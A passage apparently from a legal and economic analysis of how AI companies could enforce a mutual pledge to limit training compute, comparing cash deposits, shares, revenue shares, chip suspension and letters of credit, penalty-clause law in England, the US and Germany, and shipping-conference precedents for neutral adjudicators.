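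A percentage also needs no valuation date, which helps with companies such as OpenAI that have no daily share price. But it works poorly for Alphabet, because 14% of a mainly advertising business could be worth far more than the gain from a better model.

Giving the shares to the rivals, the obvious payees, causes the most difficulty. They would acquire part of a competitor and perhaps a say in running it. They would also profit when it does well, so they would have less reason to compete with it. Non-voting shares would leave control unchanged but wouldn't restore the incentive to compete. The custodian could sell the shares to the public and give the rivals the cash, but $194 billion of shares is more than twice what Anthropic sold in its record IPO, and a sale that size would probably depress the price.

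Mistaken forfeiture is also harder to reverse with shares than with cash. Cash can be returned with interest, but shares may have been transferred, and their holders may have voted on a merger, before the mistake is corrected.

Shares also lose value when the company does. If a breach leads to a serious accident, the shares may be almost worthless by the time the payee gets them. Lenders call it wrong-way risk when security loses value just as they need it. Combining shares with cash or a letter of credit would give the security a minimum value that doesn't depend on the company's fortunes.

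#### A share of future revenue

A company could instead promise its rivals part of its AI revenue for a set period after a breach. On annual revenue of $70 billion, a 7.7% share for one year would be $5.4 billion. If the forbidden model doubled that revenue, the same share would be $10.8 billion. The rivals would get no voting rights, and Alphabet could limit its promise to revenue from its AI products.

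The agreement would then have to define which revenue comes from AI. Alphabet could use a new model to improve its search advertising without selling the model separately, and any company could bundle AI with another product and assign most of the price to the other product. An auditor would have to separate out the AI revenue every quarter.

The payments also come from future sales, so the payee depends on the company's continued cooperation. Customers could pay into an account controlled by the custodian, which would take its percentage and pass on the rest. But a company that kept its best model for its own research would have no sales from it to share, and a company that expected AI to improve itself might use its model that way.

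#### Computing capacity

The AI companies could copy the race model's penalty, a loss of speed, by letting the custodian idle some of their chips. For rented chips, the cloud provider would agree to suspend the company's access on receiving the adjudicator's decision. For chips the company owns, the custodian would need either staff on site or technical control over the data centre.

At the speed assumed earlier, a company with 200,000 chips reaches the compute limit on the 58th day. If it used all those chips for the forbidden run, idling them for another 58 days would roughly cancel its head start. To allow for missed breaches and false forfeitures, the suspension has to last 58/0.65, or about 89 days. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, 89 days of that capacity costs about $1.1 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for the cash deposit against two months of extra sales.

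Idling a company's chips as a penalty takes time away from a company that gained time, so nobody has to estimate what the head start is worth. That is its main advantage over cash if the parties disagree about whether a two-month lead is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. But the custodian would need control over most of the chips. If it controlled only a fifth of them, it would have to keep them idle for about 15 months to take away as much computation as it would by idling all of them for three months.

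A company could get around the suspension by renting chips elsewhere, so the order has to cover its training everywhere. Idling chips that also serve customers would cut off hospitals and businesses that had no part in the breach. Lenders who financed the chips may have a prior claim on them. The custodian would do better to leave the chips idle or lend them to safety researchers than to give the capacity to rivals, who could use it to train faster. Unless the contract also bars the company from using the finished model, the company could copy the files to another site and keep selling the model.

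### Cash or a letter of credit for $5.4 billion

Each company has to keep its security in place for nine months. In the following comparison, locking up cash costs 8% a year, as before, and the bank charges 1% to 2% a year without asking for collateral.

| | Cash in escrow | Letter of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash locked up | $5.4bn | None |
| Lost return | $324m | None |
| Fees | About $2m, plus set-up | $41m to $81m |
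| Least value of the agreement, including false forfeitures | $0.59bn | $0.31bn to $0.35bn |
| Time to pay after the adjudicator's decision | One or two business days | Up to seven business days, then a transfer |

The letter of credit saves each company about $240 million to $280 million. The real saving may be smaller, because the bank will count the letter against how much it will lend the company for chips and data centres. The bank will also demand repayment as soon as it pays out. A company that had spent the $5.4 billion would have to raise it at short notice, just after an adjudicator had found it in breach.

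Anthropic's reserves should make it an acceptable customer for a group of banks. OpenAI, which is still losing money, might have to deposit cash with the bank as collateral. It would then lose the same return on its cash as with escrow and also pay the bank's fee. The contract could let each company choose its own form of security, provided that the adjudicator's decision triggers payment under either form. OpenAI would then pay more than its rivals to make the same promise, which could make it reluctant to sign.

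Cash in escrow is about a week faster than a letter of credit if the company accepts the decision, but the letter of credit may well be faster if the company goes to court. The company has to produce evidence of fraud to stop the bank from paying. It may need only a serious argument that the adjudicator got the facts or the contract wrong, and a reason why getting the money back later wouldn't be enough, to stop an escrow custodian. With so much at stake, the companies should plan for a court fight, which favours the letter of credit.

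Unlike cash, a letter of credit expires on a fixed date. If the letter lasted exactly nine months, a company accused in the final week could drag out the inspection until it expired. The letter should run for several months longer, which would cost another $4.5 million a month if the fee is 1%. It should also let the custodian draw the full sum and hold it in escrow if a dispute is still open 30 days before the letter expires and the bank hasn't extended it.

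## Drafting the payment so that courts enforce it

A letter of credit pays out within days, but a company that has just lost $5.4 billion will probably sue to get it back, arguing that the sum is a penalty. Under the penalty rule, courts in England and the United States won't enforce a sum payable on breach if it punishes instead of protecting an interest the law recognises. The three companies chose their sum to deter a breach, so they need to know how much deterrence a court will accept.

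### What rivals could recover without an agreed sum

If the contract named no sum, the rivals would have to prove how much the breach had cost them. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, shows how hard that could be. Under it, an AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extreme, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output.

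Suppose a developer is close to such profits and sells the business unit that would earn them to a company that never signed the clause. If the charity that expected the money sues in England, it can recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen at signing as a fairly likely result of a breach. A judge who regards the windfall as remote speculation will award nothing for it. Even a sympathetic judge would need proof that the unit was about to become one of the most profitable businesses in history, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

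A judge can also order a developer to keep its promise, but usually won't if damages look adequate, if the charity gave nothing in return, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with an innocent buyer. The developer therefore usually saves money by breaking the promise, because it replaces a certain payment with some chance of a smaller one.

The parties could let experts value the loss, but the developer would nominate sceptics. They could also agree in the contract that the windfall is not speculative. A judge might strike out that statement as a penalty, because it would expose the developer to billions in damages.

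The three companies are better placed in one respect, because each holds back in return for the others doing the same. But their losses would be almost as hard to prove. In the earlier example, a company that starts early sells an extra $7 billion over six months and keeps $3.5 billion as profit. Suppose it takes half of those sales from its two rivals, which together lose $1.75 billion in profit. They would have to show which customers left because of the forbidden model and which left for a lower price. If a court accepts a quarter of their claim, and a breach leads to payment 70% of the time, cheating costs the company about $0.3 billion on average.

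A court might also order the company to stop the run or, in exceptional cases, to hand over its profit. An order to stop helps only once the rivals know about the run. Handing over the $3.5 billion profit in 70% of cases would cost the company $2.45 billion on average, which is less than it gained. The contract therefore has to set a payment larger than the profit to deter a breach.

### Why courts refuse to enforce penalties

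In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court judges trace the rule to bonds that people in sixteenth-century England used to secure their promises, much like a secured pledge. The promisor agreed to pay a large fixed sum, and the bond lapsed if he kept his promise. If he broke it, the other side could collect the full sum without proving a loss. The courts of equity, which tempered the strict common law, came to treat the bond as security only and limited creditors to what they had lost. By the end of the eighteenth century, the common-law courts did the same.

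Judges have struggled to explain the rule ever since. They usually say that contract law exists to compensate people, not to punish them, and that a desperate borrower may agree to a ruinous sum. The second reason doesn't apply to AI companies, which have lawyers and are not desperate borrowers.

Economists also object that penalties can prevent a breach that would leave nobody worse off. Suppose a printer has promised to print a publisher's catalogue, and a missed deadline would cost the publisher €10,000. Another customer offers €15,000 extra for the same machine time. If the printer owes only compensation, it can take the better job, pay the publisher €10,000 and keep €5,000. A €20,000 penalty prevents this unless the publisher agrees to release the printer for a smaller payment. Because the penalty exceeds the publisher's loss, it also gives the publisher a reason to make the printer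 late.

Other economists reply that the parties know better than a judge what performance is worth to them. A penalty can protect a party that values performance for reasons a court could not measure, and it lets a newcomer with no reputation make a believable promise. Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading economic analyst of law, made this last point in *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), but he still struck down the penalty because Illinois law required him to.

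The printer's breach is harmless only because compensation reaches everyone who loses by it. A forbidden training run also puts the public at risk, so a company that had to compensate only its rivals would break the pledge too often, which strengthens the case for a larger sum. But customers lose when a better model is delayed, and penalties between competitors can also enforce a bargain that benefits only them, as in the cartel contracts. The economic case for enforcing the payment therefore depends on whether the delay makes an accident less likely, which few judges in a contract dispute would want to decide.

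### England

For a century, English judges relied on four tests that Lord Dunedin set out in *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre v New Garage* (1914). The court in that case upheld a contract term that made a garage pay £5 for each tyre it sold below the maker's list price.

| Lord Dunedin's test | Applied to the $5.4bn payment |
|---|---|
| A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow | $5.4bn is about three times the $1.75bn loss estimated above, though a worse breach could cost rivals more |
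| A sum is a penalty if the breach is a failure to pay a smaller sum of money | Irrelevant, because the company promised to refrain from something |
| A sum is presumed to be a penalty if it is payable for both serious and trivial breaches | A danger if a late record costs as much as a forbidden run |
| A sum can be valid even if nobody can estimate the loss precisely | Helpful, because nobody can measure what a head start costs rivals |

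In 2015 the UK Supreme Court, deciding two appeals together, kept these tests for simple cases but replaced the principle behind them. In the first appeal, Talal El Makdessi had helped sell control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. He broke the promise, and under the contract he lost up to $44 million of the price still due to him. The group had settled its own claim against him for $500,000. In the second, a motorist had overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour and owed £85, although the operator had lost nothing.

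The court enforced the terms in both cases. A clause is now a penalty if it burdens the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, and a clause may deter as long as it doesn't simply punish. If experienced companies with similar bargaining power and good lawyers negotiated the clause, judges start from a strong presumption that it is legitimate. English courts still use this test, and Gateley's *Default interest provisions as penalty clauses* (2025) describes its application to a loan dispute.

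Most of this reasoning applies to the three AI companies. The buyers of the advertising group needed to know that Makdessi was loyal, and the court said that no legal standard could determine what that was worth. Each AI company likewise needs to know that the other two are waiting, because otherwise it has little reason to wait. The companies also negotiate as equals.

The danger to the public also helps justify the payment. In the parking case, the court counted the interests of nearby shops and their customers, who had not signed anything. Summers (2017), in *Unresolved Issues in the Law on Penalties*, reads the decision as allowing judges to consider third parties and society as a whole. He also suggests that a clause making the party in breach hand over its profit might now be enforceable. That would support a payment of $3.5 billion. To justify the remaining $1.9 billion, the companies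 would have to persuade the court that taking away only the profit would not protect their interest in performance, because some breaches stay hidden.

A payment for breaking an AI pledge would be harder to defend than the £85 parking charge. The court could compare £85 with what councils and other car parks charged, but AI pledges have no customary price for a breach. Lord Hodge also stated a stricter version of the test. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015), he would strike down agreed damages that are extravagantly higher than the largest loss a breach could cause. Summers notes that the court did not make clear how to tell agreed damages from other payments due on breach. The $5.4 billion payment would probably survive either version, because a breach that gave the company a lasting lead could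 cost its rivals far more.

The $215 billion deposit against a lasting lead is harder to defend, though it is less excessive than it looks. In the earlier winner-takes-all example, a breach adds $140 billion to one company's expected winnings, all of it at the expense of the other two. The deposit would be about one and a half times their loss, compared with three times for the $5.4 billion sum. But this argument works only if the judge accepts that the prize is real. A sceptical judge would see a company losing about 15% of its value because of a forecast.

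An English court that finds a sum excessive can't reduce it, so it refuses to enforce the clause and the rivals have to prove their ordinary damages. Summers argues that judges are less likely to rule that a sum is a penalty because the consequences are so drastic. The rule also makes a large sum riskier for the companies, who could end up with less if they ask for $215 billion and lose than if they ask for $5.4 billion. They should give each kind of breach its own sum in a separate clause, so that a judge who rejects one can still enforce the others.

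### Deposits and property

The rule also applies to money handed over in advance. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), a bank sold land in Jamaica at auction and took a 25% deposit. The buyer paid the balance late, and the bank kept the deposit. The Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, ruled that the customary deposit was 10% and that the bank had shown no special circumstances to justify more. The bank had to return the entire deposit, including the customary 10%, less any loss it could prove.

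A deposit on a land sale shows that the buyer is serious, and judges use custom to decide how much is reasonable. The three companies have no such custom, and there is no purchase price on which to base a percentage. They would have to justify the sum with the same arguments about their interest in performance.

According to the UK Supreme Court, the rule also applies to a duty to transfer assets on breach, so a company that pledged 14% of its shares could challenge the transfer in the same way. Idling the company's chips might be easier to defend. A 58-day suspension roughly cancels the head start from the forbidden run, so the burden matches the interest it protects. A suspension of 89 days, the length needed to allow for breaches that go undetected, looks slightly more like punishment.

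### The United States

To decide whether an agreed payment is enforceable, American courts usually start with section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that judges often follow although it isn't a statute. Under section 356, the parties may fix damages at an amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is unenforceable as a penalty.

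The three companies have a good argument that the loss from a breach would be hard to prove, which gives them some freedom to estimate it. But they have no obvious way to include the danger to the public in that estimate, because the section bases damages on the loss caused by the breach and the people at risk are not claiming damages. The section also makes no allowance for the chance that a breach stays hidden, so an American judge may see the part of the deposit that exceeds the gain from a breach as punishment.

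State law differs in the details.

| State | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| California | Under section 1671(b) of the Civil Code, the clause is valid unless the challenger shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed | In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the court required a reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have anticipated |
| New York | The sum must be in reasonable proportion to the probable loss, and the loss must be hard to estimate | In 1977 the highest court upheld a clause charging half the remaining rent on a fleet of milk trucks |
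| Delaware | The loss must be uncertain and the sum reasonable | In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a $550 million merger fee |

California's rule suits the companies best of the three, because the company that wants its money back has the burden of proof and the actual result of the breach doesn't count. New York's courts also expect the challenger to prove its case, but they can be strict about the size of the payment. In 2020 the state's highest court refused to let Columbia University collect more than $1 million from a supermarket company that had defaulted on a settlement of about $262,000.

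To be reasonably sure that courts in any of these states would enforce the payment, the companies would have to set it near the rivals' anticipated loss. A deposit of $1.75 billion would deter gains of up to about $1.1 billion, a third of the profit from six months of extra sales. Better detection lowers the deposit needed. When the evaluator knew every site, it fell to $3.7 billion, about twice the rivals' loss instead of three times. Spending on inspections therefore also makes the clause easier to defend in court.

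In England, a paper in which the companies calculate that $5.4 billion is the smallest deposit that makes a breach unprofitable would help to show that the sum was proportionate. In New York, the company in breach could use the same paper against its rivals, to prove that they had never tried to estimate their loss.

#### The separate rule for bonds

Under Section 356, a court enforces a penalty in a bond only up to the loss that the breach caused. This old English rule on penal bonds is gentler than the rule for damages clauses because the bond remains partly enforceable. But it defeats the purpose of a bond that pays the full $5.4 billion on breach, because the surety could insist that the rivals prove their loss, which the fixed sum was supposed to make unnecessary.

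Bonds given to a government can escape this limit. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), Rhode Island had required a railway company to post a $100,000 bond guaranteeing that it would complete its line. The company didn't finish, and the US Supreme Court let the state keep the full amount without proving a loss. If a legislature made a bond a condition of training very large models, the companies could rely on that precedent. It doesn't cover a bond that they give one another by private agreement.

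### Germany

German law, by contrast, treats a contractual penalty as valid even if its purpose is to put pressure on the other side. Under section 343 of the Civil Code, a court can reduce a disproportionate penalty after considering every legitimate interest of the party owed performance. But section 348 of the Commercial Code removes that power if a merchant promised the penalty in the course of its business. A company that sells AI services would count as a merchant.

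German competitors already use contractual penalties to secure promises to one another. A company accused of unfair advertising or copying often signs a declaration promising to stop and to pay a penalty for each repetition. Its rival then doesn't need to sue unless the company does it again.

German courts can still use the duty of good faith to reduce a penalty, even one promised by a merchant, if it is extraordinarily disproportionate to the breach. The Federal Court of Justice held this in a 2008 case about a children's warming cushion, in which a seller had promised a penalty for every item sold and the total came to more than €50 million. German courts also examine penalties in standard terms more strictly, so the three companies should negotiate theirs individually and keep the drafts.

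A company that expects a fight over the size of the payment is better off in a German court, which can reduce the payment, than in an English court, which can refuse to enforce it. The contract should state that the penalty is owed in addition to the duty to stop the run, because under section 340 of the German Civil Code, a party that claims a penalty for non-performance gives up its right to performance.

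### Ways round the rule

#### A priced option to leave

The English rule against penalties applies only to breaches of contract. If the contract lets any company leave at any time for a fee, a company that pays the fee and leaves has not breached it, so the fee is a price and the rule does not apply. English courts accept this in principle. In *Edgeworth Capital v Ramblas Investments*, the court relied on the 2015 judgment to hold that a fee due on a specified event fell outside the rule.

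Judges look at the substance of the arrangement as well as its wording, but Summers finds it unsettled how far they can go. They may look at substance only to catch sham agreements, or as part of reading the contract as a whole, or they may be able to look past clear language to find a disguised punishment. In Australia the drafting matters less, because the High Court decided in 2012 that the rule against penalties can apply without a breach.

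American courts ask whether the option to pay gives the payer a real choice. In *Blank v. Borden* (1974), California's Supreme Court upheld a clause that let a homeowner withdraw her house from sale by paying the agent's full commission, because she had a real choice between paying and leaving the house on the market. A company that must pay $5.4 billion to gain $3.5 billion has no such choice, because no company would accept that loss.

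A real exit fee could be lower, only slightly above $3.5 billion, because a company that leaves openly is certain to pay. But a company that trains in secret has broken the contract rather than used its option to leave, so the penalty rule applies to whatever it owes. The contract would also have to drop the duty to stop the run even after paying. That duty keeps companies from treating the sum as a price, but it would turn the fee back into a payment for breach.

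#### A deposit earned back by performance

The contract could treat the returned money as a reward. Each company would pay into a fund that belongs outright to the custodian, and would earn $5.4 billion from it by keeping the pledge for six months. This approach draws on the English Makdessi case, in which two of the judges reasoned that Makdessi earned part of his sale price by staying loyal, so loyalty was a condition of payment and losing the payment was not a penalty. Summers finds no clear majority for that view. He also points to earlier cases in which the penalty rule covered shares that a defaulting buyer had to hand back, but not shares that the seller had never transferred. Who owns the money before the breach can therefore matter a great deal.

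Delaware courts are sympathetic to conditions of this kind. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the state's Supreme Court let a firm withhold deferred payments from former partners who had competed with it, without reviewing whether the sums were reasonable. California courts are more suspicious. The lender in *Ridgley* charged six months' interest for early repayment but waived the charge for borrowers who had always paid on time. The court treated the charge as a penalty for late payment and refused to enforce it.

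The companies' version is weak because each company would be earning back its own money. They could instead arrange the payments in a circle, so that the first company's $5.4 billion rewards the second, the second's rewards the third and the third's rewards the first. If all three keep the pledge, they end up where they started. A company in breach pays out its $5.4 billion and receives nothing. Each payment then buys a rival's restraint, which makes it look more like a price than a penalty. A judge could still decide that the circle is a penalty in disguise, and paying a rival to hold back risks breaking competition law. The company whose payment was due to the one in breach would also get its money back and receive its own reward, so it would profit from accusing that company.

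#### A break fee

Merger agreements contain the largest payments of this type, and American courts enforce them fairly readily. The fee in *Brazen*, payable in two stages of $200 million and $350 million, was about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value. Because the merger agreement called the fee liquidated damages, the Delaware court applied the usual test for them and found that the loss from a failed merger was uncertain and the fee reasonable.

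A judge who upholds a break fee can see what the other side has lost, including its costs and the chance of another deal. Calling the AI payment a break fee doesn't create a comparable loss, even if the payment is small relative to the company's value ($5.4 billion is about 0.4% of $1.4 trillion).

A later Delaware case shows why it may be hard to claim payment for harm to outsiders. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), which followed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the judge considered clauses requiring a buyer that abandons a merger to pay the target company the premium its shareholders would have received. Because the shareholders, not the company, would have lost that premium, making the buyer pay it to the company could be a penalty. AI companies that claimed money for a danger to the public would face the same objection. In 2024 Delaware's legislature changed the law to allow such clauses,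 but only in merger agreements.

#### A jointly owned Delaware company

Delaware law contains a more promising exception. Section 18-306 of its Limited Liability Company Act lets the members of an LLC agree that any member who breaks their agreement will suffer "specified penalties or consequences". The three AI companies could form an LLC, pay their deposits into it as capital and write the pledge into its founding agreement. An AI company that started a forbidden run would then lose its deposit.

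The statute expressly allows penalties, which the common law forbids, and Delaware's courts give great weight to what members agree. Using the act this way would still be novel. A court outside Delaware might regard a company that only holds deposits as a device to avoid the rule against penalties in that court's state, and a joint company owned by three competitors would attract the attention of competition authorities. Even so, this option has the clearest statutory support of the American options.

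#### A letter of credit

The bank pays on the adjudicator's decision and has no reason to ask whether the sum is a penalty. Courts treat the bank's duty to pay as separate from the underlying contract, but they look at that contract after the bank has paid. In *Cargill v Bangladesh Sugar* (1998), an English case about a late cargo, the buyer had a bank guarantee for 10% of the price. The Court of Appeal held that a buyer who collects on a guarantee like this must normally repay the seller anything above the buyer's actual loss, unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

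A letter of credit determines only who holds the money during a dispute. The companies should state in the contract that the payee keeps the full sum, whatever its loss. But that statement won't make the sum enforceable if the law governing the contract treats it as a penalty.

#### Choosing a foreign law

Three American companies could choose German or English law, but a court may not fully honour the choice. California's courts generally do so if the choice has a reasonable basis and the foreign rule doesn't conflict with a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute. The Restatement describes penalties as contrary to public policy, so the company in breach could argue that there is such a conflict.

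Suing in Germany doesn't fully solve the problem either, because under the European rules on choice of law, the parties can't use a foreign law to avoid a country's mandatory rules if everything else about the contract is connected with that country. The companies can strengthen the foreign connection by placing the custodian, the bank and the security abroad, and by having the contract cover their overseas data centres. Within the United States, New York and Delaware let parties to large contracts choose the state's law even if the deal has little connection with the state, but New York's rule on penalties is at least as strict as California's.

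#### Arbitration

Private arbitrators could decide whether the sum is enforceable. They would still have to apply the penalty rule of whatever law the contract names, but the advantage is that their decision is usually final. American courts can set an award aside for corruption or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers, but not merely because they misread the law. England allows appeals on points of law unless the parties exclude them.

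The New York Convention of 1958 lets courts refuse to enforce a foreign arbitration award on grounds of public policy. American courts seldom refuse on these grounds, but they have occasionally done so for penalties. In a 1980 case between a French wire maker and the American company Southwire, a federal court in Georgia enforced the award but refused an extra 5% interest that French law had added, because it considered the increase a penalty.

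Security set aside in advance makes this less of a problem. The rivals already have the money, so they don't need an American court to enforce payment. The company in breach has to bring a claim to recover it, and because it agreed to arbitrate, that claim goes back to the arbitrators. The Convention covers an agreement whose parties are all American only if it has a reasonable connection with another country, which is another reason to keep the security abroad.

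### A payment clause for the three companies

English law with arbitration in London probably suits the $5.4 billion payment best. It allows a payment meant to deter, gives weight to the fact that the parties bargained as equals, and lets the companies cite the danger to the public as a justification. German law would be a strong alternative, especially for a larger sum. The main terms could read as follows.

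| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Interests protected | Each Company holds back in reliance on the others. A breach would cost the others customers and position that no court could measure, and would expose the public to the risks that this agreement exists to reduce. |
| Payment for a forbidden run | If the Adjudicator finds that the Company exceeded the limit on computation, the Custodian shall pay out $5.4 billion. |
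| Payment for refusing access | If the Company refuses the Evaluator access that this agreement requires, the Custodian shall pay out $150 million. If the refusal continues for ten days after notice, the sum is $5.4 billion. |
| Duty to stop | Payment does not entitle the Company to continue the run or to use the resulting model. |
| Basis of the sums | Each Company took independent legal advice, negotiated the sums and considers them proportionate to the interests stated above. |
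| Disputes | English law governs this agreement. Arbitrators sitting in London shall decide all disputes, including whether a sum is enforceable. No Company may appeal on a point of law. |

A judge or arbitrator would give the statement of interests little weight if the companies had simply copied it into the contract. The companies should keep the estimates behind it, including what each expects to lose if a rival starts early and why a smaller payment wouldn't protect that company. The judge or arbitrator will assess the sum as of the day they signed, so estimates written after a breach would come too late.

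The $5.4 billion for a continued refusal is the sum most open to challenge as a penalty. It appears to treat an administrative failure like a forbidden run, which counts against the clause under Lord Dunedin's third test. The companies can answer that a long refusal may be hiding such a run, and they should state that reason in the clause.

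## Choosing who holds the money, who judges a breach and who is paid

The three companies' payment clause doesn't specify the custodian, the adjudicator or the recipient of the $5.4 billion. In the well example, one friend could both hold the money and judge the lawns, because €40 was too little to corrupt him. With billions at stake, the companies have to ask what each candidate for these roles would gain if a breach were found.

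### Why one body should not fill every role

An adjudicator that kept the forfeited money would earn $5.4 billion by finding a breach. A custodian that judged breaches but passed the money on would gain less from the result, though it would earn fees for as long as it delayed a decision.

The evaluator has a fourth role, as investigator. Once it has spent weeks counting a company's chips and told the company to stop a run, it can't decide in the company's favour without admitting a serious mistake. Suppose it wrongly accuses 2% of honest companies. If it also judges the accusations, nearly all of that 2% lose their deposits. If a separate adjudicator rejects four in five of the mistaken accusations, only 0.4% of honest companies lose theirs.

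Separate bodies also give a guilty company more chances to escape, which is why the earlier calculations let 8% of detected breaches go unpunished.

### An accounting firm as judge

Rival shipping lines in the Pacific once hired a private judge with the power to fine them. The lines belonged to associations called conferences, which set common freight rates under an exemption from US antitrust law. A line could win cargo by secretly refunding part of the agreed price.

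Early in 1958 two members of the Trans-Pacific Freight Conference of Japan threatened to resign, alleging that other members were cheating. The conference responded by appointing a "Neutral Body" to investigate complaints and impose fines. *Trans-pacific Freight Conference of Japan v. Federal Maritime Commission* (Pope, 1963), an appeal court opinion, reproduces Article 25 of the conference agreement, which created the body. The Neutral Body could demand any record from any member and had "absolute discretion" to decide whether a member had broken the rules. It could fine a member up to $10,000 for a first offence, $15,000 for a second, $20,000 for a third and $30,000 for each later one. Members promised to report one another's breaches and to cover the Neutral Body's legal liability if anyone sued it.

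Article 25 also required the Neutral Body to be independent. It could not be a member, have a financial interest in a member or be "employed by" one. The conference chose Lowe, Bingham & Thomsons, an accounting firm in Tokyo.

In January 1959 a member complained that another, States Marine Lines, had paid rebates on mandarin oranges shipped from Japan to Canada, in the form of free passage from San Francisco to Japan. The accountants inspected States Marine's records in Tokyo and found nothing conclusive, so they asked Price Waterhouse to inspect its New York records. States Marine refused. Price Waterhouse audited a competing member, United States Lines, and the Tokyo firm helped with that audit in Japan. The Neutral Body fined States Marine $10,000 for refusing access. After a second complaint about oranges in 1961, States Marine refused again, this time in Tokyo, and the Neutral Body fined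 it $15,000.

Fines on members of the Trans-Pacific Freight Conference of Japan, a group of shipping lines, went to the conference itself, according to the appeal court opinion in Go Syfert's *Trans-Pac. Freight Conf. Of Japan v. Fed. Mar. Bd*. States Marine, a member, gave notice after each fine that it would leave the conference. It also complained to the shipping regulator, which ordered the conference not to collect the fines while the case continued. On 12 April 1962 the appeal court set that order aside. It called fines the conference's most important means of enforcement and ruled that the regulator had no power to suspend them before finding a violation.

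Four days after the conference's victory, on 16 April, the regulator ruled that both accounting firms were "employed by" United States Lines, and it cancelled the fines. As Pope recounts, the conference argued that those words covered only people on a payroll. It had also resolved in August 1959 that the restriction did not apply to the Neutral Body's agents. The appeal court rejected both arguments in 1963. By then the dispute had lasted more than four years, and neither fine had settled whether States Marine paid rebates on the oranges.

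AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can probably already work for several developers. If the contract demands complete independence, a company in breach will search the evaluator's client list for a reason to cancel the forfeiture. The contract should list which relationships disqualify an evaluator and require it to disclose any others before the pledge begins.

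### What the court required of a private judge

The shipping conferences took that approach in their later rules. Under a version that covered the Trans-Pacific conference and a sister conference, the members chose the Neutral Body by a two-thirds vote. It had to disclose its business with members, but that business disqualified it only when the accused shipping line was its client. Its decisions were final, and it could find a breach if the information persuaded it that one had occurred, without having to follow the rules of evidence or a legal burden of proof.

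States Marine challenged these rules too, and the appeal court in Washington ruled on 8 March 1967. Its opinion, in Go Syfert's *States Marine Lines, Inc. v. Fed. Mar. Comm'n*, examines the rules one by one.

| Rule | Court's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Neutral Body may inspect records without warning | Fair | A warning would give a line time to hide them |
| The accused has 15 days to answer | Fair | It already knows roughly what the investigators are looking for, and they can allow more time |
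| The complainant stays anonymous | Fair | Lines would not otherwise risk angering the shippers who took the rebates |
| Fines have only a maximum | Fair | The maximum rises with repeated offences, and the Neutral Body can consider mitigating circumstances |
| The complainant may be a client of the Neutral Body | Unfair without an outside check | Professional ethics may not be enough |
| The Neutral Body may rely on evidence it withholds from the accused | Unfair | The accused cannot answer it |
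| Nobody reviews the decision | Unfair | One body investigates, judges and fines |

The court wanted "specific, realistic guarantees against arbitrary and injurious action", though it did not require the protections of a criminal trial. It recommended a solution the US government had proposed, in which independent arbitrators would review each fine and see only the evidence that the accused had seen. The Neutral Body could keep an informant's name secret, but it would have to prove its case without the secret material.

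The court acknowledged in a footnote that this solution could keep the arbitrators from seeing evidence that helps the accused. An AI contract could avoid this by letting a lawyer for the accused company read everything, on condition that the lawyer reveals no names to the company.

The regulator objected that a review would cause delay and that some candidates for the Neutral Body would refuse to serve if anyone could overturn their decisions. The court replied that an immediate review need not make the system ineffective. Delay matters more to the AI companies, but they can take the money from the accused company before the review and give it to the payee afterwards.

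The anonymity rule suits AI companies well. One witness said that a shipping line could not get away with "breaking shippers' rice bowls". A cloud provider that noticed a forbidden training run would be in a similar position, because it could lose one of its largest customers by reporting the run.

The 1967 ruling would not bind a private contract between AI companies. The court reasoned that shipping conferences were semi-public bodies, because Congress let them restrict competition and a line could hardly survive outside one. But the draft contract chooses arbitration in London, where the Arbitration Act 1996 similarly requires arbitrators to act impartially and give each side a reasonable opportunity to answer the other. The draft waives appeals on points of law, but the companies can't waive this duty, and a judge can set aside an award if the arbitrators seriously violate it.

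### A fine imposed by a vote of rivals

States Marine also belonged to the Pacific Coast European Conference, which had no neutral judge. Its members decided guilt and set the fine by a three-quarters vote of those present, with the accused line not voting. The agreement gave the accused no right to see the evidence or answer it.

Five days after the 1967 judgment, the conference's lawyer advised it to adopt fairer rules. According to Wilkey (1970) in *Pacific Coast European Conference v. Federal Maritime Commission*, the change needed the consent of all 22 members and failed to get it. In June, 21 members voted for it, including States Marine, but States Marine then withdrew its vote and the member that had been absent voted against it. That August, the conference's comptroller reported that States Marine had paid rebates.

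States Marine obtained a court order that let the conference judge it but not collect a fine, and left the conference on 1 December 1967. The other members then found it guilty and fined it $130,000. The regulator declared the fine void in June 1968. The conference argued on appeal that it had followed fair procedures even though its agreement did not contain them. In 1970 the appeal court held that this was not enough, because the accused must be able to read the rules before its trial.

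The court still let the conference try States Marine again under new, fairer rules, although the line had left before the conference adopted them. The new rules changed the procedure for judging whether the line had kept its promises, but not the promises themselves. Wilkey wrote that a line that could avoid trial by resigning would have "too easy an out".

The AI companies should write the whole procedure for judging a breach into the contract before anyone deposits money. They also need a way to fix the procedure if a court finds part of it unfair. If everyone must agree to every change, a company that expects to be accused can block the fix. The contract could let the arbitrators replace an unfair procedural rule but forbid them to change the compute limit or the payment.

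### A $9.1 million penalty and a $150,000 bond

Later penalties were far larger. The American West African Freight Conference imposed one of $9,118,301 on a member, Medafrica Line, for violating the shipping regulator's rules. Medafrica asked a federal court in New York to block the penalty. In March 1984 the judge barred the conference from collecting it until the regulator had ruled on Medafrica's complaint and any arbitration had ended, and in return required Medafrica to post a $150,000 bond (Lasker, 1984).

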